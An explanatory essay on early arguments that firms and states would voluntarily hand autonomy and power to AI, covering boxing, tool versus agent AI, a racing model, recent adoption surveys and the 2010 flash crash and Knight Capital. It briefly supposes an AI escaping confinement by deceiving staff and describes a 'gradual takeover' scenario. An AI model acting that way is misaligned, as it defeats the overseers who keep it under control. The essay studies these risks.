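# Early arguments that people would hand autonomy and power to AI systems

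## What does it mean to say that people would hand power to AI?

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) describe two main ways an AI system could come to act outside human control. In the more familiar account, a research group builds a powerful AI and tries to confine it, but the AI escapes, perhaps by deceiving a member of staff or finding a flaw in the software around it. In the other, the makers voluntarily give the AI autonomy because it earns more, reacts faster or fights better when it does not have to wait for them, and someone eventually puts it in charge of something important. A handful of writers developed this second account during the 2010s.

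In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), Kaj Sotala wrote that most discussion assumed that developers want strict control and that the AI has a motive to break free. He asked readers to consider creators who release the system themselves, or who give it control of a major corporation and its resources. He also described an intermediate case in which an AI officially only advises a company, but its advice has never been wrong and no employee will risk their job by going against it.

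"Power" covers more than formal authority. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) count a machine as wielding power if it makes decisions directly, or if it carries out people's decisions in a way that leaves those people reliant on it. An AI chief executive would hold power directly, while an AI that did a company's many small daily jobs would hold power because the company depended on it, even if people gave all the orders.

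### The terms

A chess program is a narrow AI because it can beat any human at chess but do nothing else. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) would perform at or above human level across a wide range of tasks, including new ones. Sotala and Yampolskiy draw this distinction for simplicity and concede that the line may not be clean.

Confinement, or boxing, means keeping an AI in a restricted environment so that it cannot affect the world without authorization. A basic version is a computer in a locked room with no network connection, whose operators read its answers off a screen. Some leakage is unavoidable, because no one could observe an AI in a box that let nothing out. Voluntary release means that people who could have kept an AI confined deliberately give it autonomy.

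The literature also distinguishes AI systems by what they do with their conclusions. An oracle AI is a hypothetical AGI that only answers questions. A tool AI computes and displays options but leaves every action to a person. The model for this was Google Maps, which *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) described as scoring possible routes and showing the best one. The user can then take that route or ignore it. An agent AI chooses actions and carries them out itself, as a driverless taxi does when it picks a route and drives it.

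Oracles and tools look alike from the outside, and writers have not always distinguished between them. Karnofsky insisted that the oracles he had read about were agents in a box, with goals that their human keepers hoped to hold in check, whereas his tool would have no goals. Sotala and Yampolskiy nevertheless discussed his proposal under the heading of oracle AI. The distinction between tools and agents has lasted better than the one between tools and oracles. RAND, the American research institute, has used it to compare economic growth in a "Tool World" and an "Agent World" from 2025 to 2045.

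Delegation means giving a system the power to decide and act without a person approving each case. A spam filter is a small delegation, since it decides which messages to hide and the owner of the account never looks at most of them. How far a delegation goes depends on where people stand in relation to the "loop" in which a machine takes in information, decides and acts:

- In the loop, a person must approve each action. A bank transfer that waits for the customer to press "confirm" works this way.
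- On the loop, a person watches and can intervene, like a driver who uses adaptive cruise control with a foot near the brake.
- Out of the loop, no person is involved. An airbag fires before the driver could form an opinion about it.

### "We will simply keep it contained"

These writers were answering the objection that there is little to fear from a potentially dangerous AI, because its makers can confine it and limit what it may do. Sotala called this a somewhat common argument in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), a series of blog posts. The usual reply was that a sufficiently intelligent AI would escape through social engineering or a weakness in its physical security. That reply depends on what a mind far more intelligent than any existing one could do, and a sceptic can reasonably say that nobody knows.

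The argument from voluntary release applies even if the box works perfectly, because its owners may stop wanting to use it. Sotala added that one careful group's success would do limited good if another group later built an AI and deliberately released it. The argument depends on how companies, armies and individuals behave rather than on the abilities of a hypothetical superintelligence, so there is at least some history to test it against. Some of that history may count against it, since people do sometimes refuse to use a profitable technology, or regulate it heavily.

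Critics also objected that the case for AI risk required a long chain of events, each of which had to happen: someone builds an AGI, the AGI escapes, it becomes powerful, and it does all this before anyone notices. Karnofsky called the scenario "far more specific and conjunctive than it appears at first glance." He had raised the point a year earlier in a published exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a supporter of the Singularity Institute (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Karnofsky argued there that the institute's work mattered only if AI made a very sudden leap and that leap took the form of a program rewriting its own code. Tallinn answered that there could be several kinds of leap, all of them dangerous, and that people needed to think about every one.

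In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, the opening post of his series, Sotala (2016) argued that the scenarios are disjunctive, meaning that several routes lead to an outcome and any one of them is enough. Blocking a single route therefore achieves little.

A scenario's probability depends on whether it needs every step in a chain or only one of several routes. If it needs five steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole chain is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. That is probably lower than someone who found each step plausible would guess. Each additional route, by contrast, raises the chance of the result. If four independent routes lead to it and each has a 20 percent chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 percent.

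These numbers are only illustrations, and the routes by which an AI might gain autonomy are unlikely to be independent, since the same commercial pressure could create several of them at once. Extra routes also raise the probability of only one step, the AI gaining autonomy. If voluntary release made that step certain, the probability of the whole five-step chain would rise only from 33 to 41 percent, because someone must still build the AGI and it must still turn out to be dangerous. So the disjunctive argument is a good answer to people who are confident that AI can be confined, but a much weaker one to people who doubt the other steps.

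### The authors and their readers

This strand of work developed around one small institution and one web forum. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build safe advanced AI. The institute later turned to the dangers of such systems, and in 2012 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to Burden and colleagues, the field in those years concentrated on how hard it would be to give a superintelligent AI the right goals and predict what it would do. Researchers treated the question of whether its owners would set it free as secondary.

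Holden Karnofsky came to the subject as co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that people had repeatedly asked to assess the Singularity Institute. He tried out the tool idea on Tallinn in a phone call and a series of emails in May and June 2011, then published it in 2012 as part of a long explanation of why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. He posted the essay only to LessWrong, a discussion forum, because he believed everyone interested would see it there. The essay gave later writers a definite alternative to the autonomous agent, one they could attack or defend.

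One of the objections already appeared in the emails. Tallinn asked whether competing groups would not face enormous strategic pressure to cut the time their systems spent waiting for the next human interaction. Karnofsky agreed that the pressure would exist but thought it hardly relevant, because the first reckless owner to switch on such a system would probably win outright. He was picturing a short contest with one winner, whereas the argument that firms would keep loosening control over their systems year after year, each watching the others, depends on a long competition among many firms.

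Sotala, then at MIRI, and Roman Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville, wrote the survey that gave the subject its first systematic treatment. It appeared as a technical report in 2013, and *Physica Scripta* published a version on 19 December 2014, in a volume dated 2015. They intended it as an overview of the field for both newcomers and veterans, and most of its 33 pages review other people's proposals for making AGI safe. On this subject, it added the claim that owners of an oracle AI would be tempted to turn it into an agent, with supporting cases from finance, weapons and medicine. Sotala and Yampolskiy still listed both confinement and oracle AI among the more promising proposals for the medium term.

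Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer, published *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* on his website in 2016. He argued that agents would outcompete tools in the market and would also be better at learning and reasoning, so anyone who chose a tool for safety would be at a disadvantage in both respects.

Sotala's blog series began in April of the same year, funded by the Foundational Research Institute. It rearranged the survey's material into separate routes by which an AI could gain power or autonomy. In a LessWrong thread about *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, he said he hoped to develop the posts partly by talking with people who were more sceptical. The series grew into a book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (Sotala 2019), in a volume edited by Yampolskiy. The volume came out in 2018 but is dated 2019. The chapter added combinations of routes and turned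 some of them into short example scenarios.

The five texts provide less independent support than five separate arguments would. Sotala wrote or co-wrote three of them, and the 2016 post on autonomy draws openly on two sections of the survey, often in the same words. Karnofsky disagreed with the main point. Only Branwen's essay argues at length from a different starting point, the technical advantages of agency.

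### Two lines of argument and three claims

Sotala and Yampolskiy gave at least two separate arguments that AGI poses a catastrophic risk, by which they meant serious damage on a global scale with ten million or more deaths. The first is that AI already automates many jobs, AGIs should do most jobs better than people, and a society that depends on them will let them make more and more of its decisions. The second is that AGIs could quickly become far more numerous or intelligent. This could happen if a conceptual breakthrough let them run on much less hardware, if they designed ever faster hardware for themselves, or if they became able to improve their own software at increasing speed.

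The argument that people will come to rely on AI doesn't depend on a sudden jump in AI capability, so even a reader who thinks an "intelligence explosion" is fantasy has to address it. This is much of its value to the wider case. Gradual and sudden change can also combine. Sotala pointed out in 2016 that an AI which had gradually acquired a great deal of power might later find a way to increase it abruptly. But a gradual process also gives people time to notice and correct mistakes. The survey acknowledges this, but warns that a slow transition could also leave more AGIs spread through the economy and make them harder to contain.

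The survey's four-sentence summary of the reliance argument goes from the automation of jobs to machines that people can no longer easily replace. This kind of reasoning combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The claim that people will delegate is about motives, and the record of trading firms, armed forces and offices is direct evidence about it. Its critics at the time included Blay Whitby, a writer on the ethics of AI whom the survey cites. He saw no consistent historical trend of the most intelligent people acquiring the most authority, and he expected computers to augment people rather than replace them. His observation about intelligence seems right, but it does not address the motives Sotala and Yampolskiy had in mind, which were cost, speed and quality.

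The claim that delegation will be hard to reverse means that people will come to depend on the systems they delegate to. Someone can switch off an email spam filter in a minute, but building owners who replaced lift attendants with push buttons decades ago would find it much harder to go back, because the attendants, the budget for their wages and the passengers' old habits are all gone. Lifts also show that delegation can be nearly permanent without doing great harm.

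To conclude that handing power to AI would be catastrophic, one also needs a claim about the machines themselves. Sotala and Yampolskiy argued that a powerful AGI could cause a catastrophe through indifference to human values, without being hostile, and they thought those values very difficult to specify in a program. Someone can accept the arguments about delegation and dependence and still reject this claim. The survey reports that the economist Robin Hanson thought AGI might make the economy double in months rather than years, but regarded the change mainly as an economic transition comparable to the Industrial Revolution.

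The distinction also matters for policy. Some people had told Karnofsky that humans would choose to build agents to gain power quickly and outrun their rivals. He replied that, even if this were true, the sensible response would be security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. He thought research into friendly goals would not help, because anyone reckless enough to launch such an agent would not take the time to use that research.

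Sotala's 2018 post combines all three claims in one scenario, which he called "the gradual takeover". Corporations, governments and individuals voluntarily turn functions over to narrow AI systems, and continued upgrades give some of those systems general intelligence. People know the arrangement is risky, but by then much of society is built around it, it is profitable, and the systems are very good at giving people what they want, at least for the time being.

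## Why would firms give AI systems control?

Sotala's "gradual takeover" starts with ordinary business decisions. A company gives a task to a machine because the machine costs less, then gives it another, and no manager along the way has to want an AI in charge. Sotala and Yampolskiy supplied the economic half of this reasoning in their survey, and Sotala extended it to the control of whole companies in his posts and his chapter. It has four steps:

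1. Machines take over tasks because they are cheaper, faster or better. A machine that does a job almost as well as a person can still win if it costs less to buy and maintain than the person's salary.
2. The tasks left over reward generality. Narrow AI often needs major changes, or a complete redesign, before it can do a new task. The work that remains for people is therefore work that needs flexibility, and a system that could learn many kinds of it would be very profitable.
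3. Running a business well requires the freedom to act. A firm that wants the full benefit of an AI manager has to let it manage.
4. Firms that delegate outcompete firms that do not. The others have to follow, and each then wants systems that are smarter and more autonomous than its rivals'.

Firms replace workers with cheaper machines. Sotala and Yampolskiy gave the examples of vending machines replacing shop attendants and programs that search legal documents replacing lawyers and their aides. They added that a machine can take over the expert part of a job and leave the rest to someone less skilled. But a firm can automate much of its work while the same people still make all the decisions they made before, such as what to sell.

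The claim about generality is plausible, with a qualification. Suppose an insurer employs 90 clerks for routine claims and 10 for unusual ones. Once software handles the routine claims, a program that could handle the unusual ones would eliminate the whole remaining wage bill, but it would save the same ten salaries as before. The incentive grows only if the insurer grows, for instance because cheaper processing brings in more customers and so more unusual claims. Sotala and Yampolskiy assumed something like this when they wrote that such work would make up an increasing portion of the economy.

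The argument depends most on its third step, which has the least support. Sotala wrote that automation "inherently involves" giving AI systems whatever agency they need to run the company better. He argued that an AI manager could think faster than a person, take in more information and work for a single purpose, without the office politics common in large organizations. These are reasons to expect good decisions from an AI manager, but they do not show that the benefit disappears if a person has to approve those decisions. That depends on how long approval takes compared with how long the decision can wait. An online shop that adjusts thousands of prices every hour cannot have a manager check each one, but a company choosing a site for a factory loses almost nothing if its directors spend a week reviewing the AI's recommendation.

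The argument about competition assumes that the AI is good at the job. If a firm hands its pricing to a poor system, it loses money and its competitors learn from the mistake, so competition can also slow delegation. But competition does not prevent harm to outsiders. A firm weighs its own profit against its own risk, so if the risk to everyone else is larger, it may delegate more than society would want, even when it has judged its own interests correctly.

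### Where the pressure should be strongest

Sotala and Yampolskiy also expected autonomous systems to become increasingly dominant in any broad field that combines high stakes, adversaries and a need to act fast. They wrote that if the adversaries also use increasingly autonomous systems, the result is an arms race in which a participant may have little choice but to give these systems more and more control.

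When the stakes are high, even a small advantage is valuable, and a firm with adversaries falls behind if it doesn't keep improving. But the need for speed is what leads firms to remove human approval. Without it, a firm could use the best AI available and still have a person approve what it proposes.

Card fraud meets the whole condition. The sums are large, thieves change their methods when banks learn to spot them, and a bank has to accept or refuse a payment while the customer waits at the till. Banks delegated this decision to software that is not an AGI. The software flags a card as possibly stolen when it is used in an unusual way, and the owner may first hear of it when a payment fails. Sotala and Yampolskiy cited such false alarms as an everyday example of the problems autonomous systems cause. The software's power is narrow, though. It can block a payment, but a phone call can usually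 reverse the block, and staff still run the bank and decide how much fraud to tolerate.

Companies have been relatively quick to use AI agents for knowledge management, the work of organizing and finding what a company's staff know. This work does not meet the condition, because it has no adversary and an answer can usually wait. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* describes a 2026 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey that asked about agent use in each business function. The functions where the most respondents reported scaling agents were IT (12 percent), knowledge management (11 percent) and software engineering (10 percent), and the lowest was manufacturing (3 percent).

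This suggests that something other than rivalry drives much of the early adoption. It does not refute Sotala and Yampolskiy, who described one condition that favours autonomy without claiming that autonomy would appear only there. A likely reason for the early adoption is that mistakes in these uses do little harm. An agent that retrieves the wrong document, for example, wastes a few minutes of someone's time. If so, firms may begin where the stakes are low, and high-stakes fields could follow only after years of good experience.

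The survey lists corporate management, along with fraud detection and warfare, as a field that would benefit from all the intelligence it can get. Companies face high stakes and real competition, but their boards often take months to decide on a merger. The condition therefore applies much better to the fast parts of a company, such as pricing or bidding for advertisements, than to the company as a whole.

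### Two ways to hand over control

In his chapter, Sotala distinguished two forms of handover. A firm can give an existing system more authority, or it can add new abilities by upgrading that system or introducing another.

A firm might use a program to pay suppliers' invoices. If the finance director raises the amount it may pay without a signature from $500 to $50,000, the program gains authority without becoming more capable. If an update instead enables it to read contracts and settle disputes over late deliveries, the payment limit stays at $500, but employees no longer handle those disputes. Sotala noted that the two forms blend into each other, because an upgraded system that takes over people's work becomes more powerful and also leaves fewer people in the loop.

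Delegation is easier to track when a company raises an AI system's payment limit than when it upgrades the system. Someone has to authorize the higher limit, which creates a record of who approved it and when, and gives people a chance to object. An upgrade may arrive as a routine software purchase, without anyone having to ask whether the company wants to delegate more.

Such upgrades can also be large. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes progress on CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. AI systems succeeded roughly 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. A company that signed up for an AI assistant at the start of that period could have had a very different system by the end without deciding to delegate more.

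Sotala warned that firms or states competing in this way could end up in a "race to the bottom of human control", each giving its AI systems more autonomy to gain an edge over the others. He compared this to governments cutting taxes or regulations to attract businesses. Good intentions may not be enough to prevent such a race, since every government might prefer that nobody cut taxes and still cut its own. But a race can also stop well short of the bottom, as governments do still tax companies.

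Sotala expected this race only if regulation was insufficient. In a LessWrong discussion of his 2018 post, he suggested that some kind of regulation might help if many corporations began to run their daily business with early forms of AGI, but he said the rules would have many details to get right and that he was no expert on regulation. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, published later, is less tentative about the danger. Its baseline outcome is a vicious cycle in which people voluntarily grant AIs more and more power, even if developers learn to align an AI with its user's wishes.

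### A model of racing

For a simplified version of such a race, Sotala referred readers to a mathematical model from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first true AI, on the assumption that it will be extremely powerful. The rules are:

- There are n teams. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum called µ.
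- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety, c − s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first and wins.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI succeeds, it receives 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

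The value of µ sets how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is large, a less capable team usually can't catch up by cutting precautions. If µ is close to 0, the winner depends almost entirely on which team takes the most risk.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose there are two teams, with µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both start with a safety level of 0.80, and each has a 50 percent chance of winning.

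If one team lowers its safety to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. A win is worth about 0.80 to it and a loss nothing, so it gains about 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008. But its AI is also one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team has a reason to lower its safety. The same is true of the other team, and both have a reason to keep cutting until the gain and the loss are equal, at a safety level of 0.50, where the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

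Neither team has made a mistake, but each team's expected payoff at that point is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If both had kept to total safety, each would have won half the time with no risk of disaster, for an expected payoff of 0.5.

For n teams without information, the equilibrium safety level is µ/(en), or total safety if that fraction is 1 or more. More teams mean less safety, because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose from making its own AI dangerous. Lower enmity (e) increases safety. If e falls from 1 to 0.5 in the two-team example, both teams choose total safety and the risk disappears.

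Information about capabilities makes the danger worse. If each team knows its own capability, a weak team knows that it can win only against another weak team, so it cuts precautions heavily. In the two-team example, a team with capability c chooses a safety level of c/2. If everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead. A leader who is 0.2 ahead chooses 0.2, because at any higher level the other team could overtake it by abandoning nearly all precautions. The average gap between two random capabilities is one third, so the average safety level is also one third.

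With µ = 1 and e = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |

Adding teams can reduce the danger when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that takes risks. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent. Armstrong and colleagues still thought that encouraging teams to merge was the most helpful way to influence the number of teams, and they also recommended building trust between teams.

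The model is about cutting safety precautions and doesn't include delegating decisions to machines, so it supports the argument about firms only by analogy. The analogy replaces safety with human control and the score with commercial success.

The analogy is loose. The formula c − s assumes that precautions slow a team down, but it is an open question whether human control is a handicap for firms that delegate to AI. A reader in the LessWrong thread *AI arms race* objected that teams might need some safety for their AI to work well in the real world. Similarly, a company may need some human control so that employees catch the AI's errors before customers do.

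The model also ends as soon as one team wins, like the contest Karnofsky pictured, whereas firms can tighten their controls after watching a rival fail. A cautious firm may even gain from that failure, as Knight Capital's competitors could when faulty trading software cost the company $440 million in 2012, but in the model a disaster leaves every team with nothing. Armstrong and colleagues come closest to describing Sotala's race when they remark that teams might reach the equilibrium in practice by repeatedly reducing their safety slightly in response to one another.

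### What firms were doing in 2025 and 2026

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, conducted in May and June. The survey defined agents as AI systems that act in the real world and can autonomously plan and carry out several steps of a workflow. Among organizations with annual revenues of at least $1 billion, the share scaling agents in at least one function rose from 27 to 40 percent in a year. Among smaller organizations, it stayed at about 22 percent. These figures do not support Sotala's expectation that start-ups would take more risks with autonomous AI than established companies, though most firms with revenues below $1 billion are not start-ups.

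The share of respondents who attributed any of their organization's earnings before interest and taxes to AI was about 37 percent in both years. Only about 6 percent called the effect significant and put it at 5 percent of earnings or more. Yet 80 percent said that AI had made them personally more productive. If firms that used agents were already outperforming the rest, one would expect some sign of it in these numbers.

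Flat profits are compatible with strong competitive pressure. If every firm in an industry adopts the same tool, competition can force them to pass the savings on to customers as lower prices, so nobody's profit rises, but a firm that refused the tool would still lose business. A better test would compare adopters with similar firms that held back. Tinkoff and colleagues found that their small group of high performers redesigned workflows around AI instead of inserting it into existing ones. That fits the idea that the gains go to firms willing to reorganize, but a redesigned workflow can still have a person approving the result.

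AI has also replaced workers more slowly than managers predicted. In 2025, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce their organization's workforce over the following year, about double the share who later reported a reduction. About a fifth said operating costs had constrained their use of AI, so the market argument's assumption that AI is the cheap option does not always hold.

None of these figures measures authority. An agent that plans ten steps, carries out nine and then waits for a manager's approval fits McKinsey's definition as well as one that never waits. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* says that AI systems "already operate with high autonomy" as of 2026, but a system may be able to work alone without having its owner's permission to put the results into effect.

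In its Economic Index report of September 2025, Anthropic examined how businesses used Claude through its programming interface, which lets a company's own software call the model directly. It classed 77 percent of these uses as automation, where the user hands over a task instead of working through it with the model, compared with about 50 percent on Claude.ai, the chat website. But the businesses were early adopters and customers of a single supplier, and the 77 percent figure doesn't show how much was at stake in each task or whether anyone checked the result.

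Programming at Anthropic shows the difference between giving AI work and giving it authority. By mid-2026 Claude was writing about 80 percent of the company's code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human review of that code as the new limit on the pace of work. Even so, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company reported in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not believe the pace had doubled.

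Sotala and Yampolskiy described how, when machines speed up part of a development process, the parts that still need people become the bottleneck. By Amdahl's law, the more of the process a firm has already automated, the more it gains from removing the people who remain. Suppose that writing a program takes 80 percent of the time and reviewing it takes 20 percent. If AI makes the writing instantaneous, the job goes five times as fast, and all the remaining time is review. Halving the review time would then make the job ten times as fast as it was originally, and cutting it by nine tenths would make the job fifty times as fast.

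At Anthropic, AI was writing most of the code, but people still approved it, and this took them more and more time. If a competitor let AI approve code and its products remained reliable, Anthropic would have to decide how much speed to give up to keep its human reviewers.

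## What did the 2010 flash crash and Knight Capital show?

Anthropic could keep its human reviewers and accept slower progress, but a high-frequency trading firm that had a person approve every decision could not compete at all. These firms use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second. They make a tiny profit on each trade, trade in enormous volume and seldom hold anything for long. They handed these decisions to software long before anyone had a capable general AI, so writers on AI risk treated trading as a precedent.

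Suppose a firm offers to buy a share at $50.00 and to sell it at $50.01, and earns a cent each time it does both. If bad news makes the share worth $49.90, the firm must cancel its offer to buy before a faster trader sells to it at the old price. By the time a manager had approved the cancellation, the firm would already have bought the share for $50.00. *Self-organised criticality in high frequency finance* (2021) describes earlier research on crashes between 2006 and 2011, which found a shift to an all-machine market at timescales of around half a second.

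People still choose the strategy and limit how much the software may risk, and they can switch it off. That puts them on the loop if events unfold slowly enough for them to intervene.

Sotala and Yampolskiy cited the 2010 flash crash as an example of narrow AI doing harm before a human supervisor could react. They expected financial firms to adopt most advances toward AGI quickly, because trading programs gain from being faster and drawing on more kinds of knowledge. People would then have little opportunity to vet the programs' decisions.

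The trading firm Knight Capital's huge loss in 2012 suggested to Sotala that some companies would risk giving an AI control if the potential profit was large enough. He was answering the objection that companies might hesitate because a malfunction could ruin them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, drew a similar lesson from Knight.

### The flash crash, minute by minute

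On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was down 3.9 percent on the day at 2:40 p.m. and 9.2 percent a few minutes later, according to preliminary figures from the SEC and CFTC (2010). The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees American share markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission oversees futures markets. Their staffs published a joint reconstruction that September, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

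The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large companies. An investor who owns shares can sell E-minis as a form of insurance, because the sale makes money if the index falls. The regulators' staffs set out this sequence, in New York time:

- By 2:30, bad news about European government debt had unsettled the market. The value of orders waiting to buy E-minis had dropped from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.
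- At 2:32, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. Press reports identified the company as Waddell & Reed.
- Over the next few minutes, high-frequency traders and others bought what the program sold. The high-frequency traders accumulated about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they normally held.
- From 2:41 to 2:44, they sold about 2,000 of these contracts while the program went on selling. The price fell 3 percent in four minutes.
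- In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, many of them with one another, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell another 1.7 percent, and waiting buy orders shrank to $58 million.
- At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds.
- At 2:45:33, trading resumed. The price steadied and soon began to rise.
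- At about 2:51, the program finished selling, in a market that was by then rising rapidly.

The fund set its program to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. If traders exchanged 100,000 contracts in one minute, the program's target for the next was 9,000. If fast firms then doubled the volume by passing contracts back and forth, the target rose to 18,000, although no additional buyer had appeared.

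The exchange's safeguard, Stop Logic, interrupts another kind of feedback. Many investors leave standing instructions to sell if a price drops to a certain level, so one sale can set off the next. Stop Logic halts trading when such a cascade would move the E-mini by more than six index points, then about half a percent. During the halt, traders can place or cancel orders, but no trades go through. The five-second pause was hardly long enough for a person to work out what was happening, so much of the benefit probably came from giving other firms' software time to place orders.

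A second crisis hit individual shares just as the E-mini was recovering. Many trading firms had set their systems to stop if prices moved too far, so that staff could check for faulty data and assess the risk. Each pause was sensible on its own, but together the pauses removed many of the buyers. Some sell orders then met only "stub quotes", token offers that market makers post at absurd prices to meet their duty to always quote a price. Shares in a few well-known companies sold for a penny, and others for $100,000. By about 3:00 most prices were back to normal, and that evening the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at least 60 percent away from the 2:40 price.

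Some firms went back to trading by hand during those minutes, but they had to limit themselves to a few securities because people could not keep up with a nearly tenfold rise in volume. This supports the AI-risk writers' point better than the crash itself does. The firms still had the authority to take over from their machines and skilled people to do it, but those people could handle only part of the work.

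The competitive argument fits the decision that set off the crash less well. Competition forced high-frequency firms to exclude people from their trades, but this fund was hedging its shares and did not need to trade milliseconds faster than anyone else. Within the previous year, it had made a similar sale using a mixture of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours. On 6 May, although a slower method was available, it handed over its judgment to a program that ignored both price and time, and finished in 20 minutes. Nobody has established why it chose that program.

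### Who or what caused the crash?

Many people blamed the fast traders. In a survey of American retail financial advisers in June 2010, over 80 percent named "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" as the main contributor to the day's volatility. The joint findings put more weight on the fund's sale and on how other programs reacted to it. Bart Chilton, one of the CFTC's commissioners, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". CME Group, which owns the exchange, said its futures market had continued to absorb orders in an orderly way while the market for shares was in crisis. It had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the fund's sale was only 1.3 percent of the E-minis traded that day, which makes it hard to treat the sale as a sufficient cause.

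In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used confidential records of every E-mini transaction from 3 to 6 May, including the accounts on each side, to examine the fast traders' role. They divided the accounts that traded actively on the first three days without building up large positions into high-frequency traders and slower market makers. They kept each account in its category on 6 May, however it behaved that day. Then they compared how each group's holdings moved with the price, second by second.

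When prices collapsed, the market makers changed their trading pattern, but the high-frequency traders did not. Both groups were net buyers as prices fell, but their combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, compared with the 75,000 on sale. On the earlier days, the price tended to rise in the second after high-frequency traders bought more than they sold, which suggests they were profiting from slower traders' outdated offers. An early presentation of the research, also titled *The Flash Crash*, stated flatly that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash.

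That conclusion is fair if it means that the traders did not start the crash, but traders can behave as usual and still make a crash worse. Their habit of passing contracts around quickly was harmless on a calm day, but on 6 May it inflated the volume figure that controlled the fund's program. The regulators' account relied partly on a preliminary version of this research, so the two do not independently confirm each other.

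On 21 April 2015, the US Department of Justice charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a London-based trader, with 22 counts including fraud and market manipulation in connection with the flash crash. It accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders he intended to cancel in order to mislead other traders about supply or demand. According to Encyclopedia.pub, his orders shortly before the crash amounted to about $200 million in bets that the market would fall, and he replaced or modified them 19,000 times before cancelling them. The CFTC considered him at least significantly responsible for the imbalance in orders. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016.

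His guilty plea established that he broke the law, but not how much of the crash he caused. His orders were worth about a twentieth of the fund's sale, although an order can mislead other traders even if it is never carried out. The case adds to the argument about delegation the risk that a dishonest trader can exploit software that reacts to other people's orders faster than anyone can check them.

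### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about 10 percent of trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, traces the firm's loss on 1 August 2012 to a mistake in installing a software update. The failure involved no intelligent behaviour by software.

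The update was for SMARS, an automated system that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The New York Stock Exchange was about to launch a program for small investors, and Knight wrote code so that its customers could take part. From 27 July, staff installed the code on SMARS's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one of them. Knight had no rule requiring a colleague to check the work, and nobody noticed.

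The eighth server still held an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code used the same on-off signal that had once activated Power Peg. The old function originally counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere and did not retest the function. After that change, if a customer asked for 1,000 shares, the server could buy 1,000 and keep buying.

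From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally did not read them. The market opened at 9:30 with the fault still in place.

At Knight Capital, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders. Senior staff saw an unusually large position building up as soon as the market opened, but could not quickly tell where it came from. Their main monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, so people had to spot problems themselves. It did not display the limits it was supposed to help staff enforce, and its figures fell behind on busy days. The account where the unwanted shares collected had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the orders when the account passed it.

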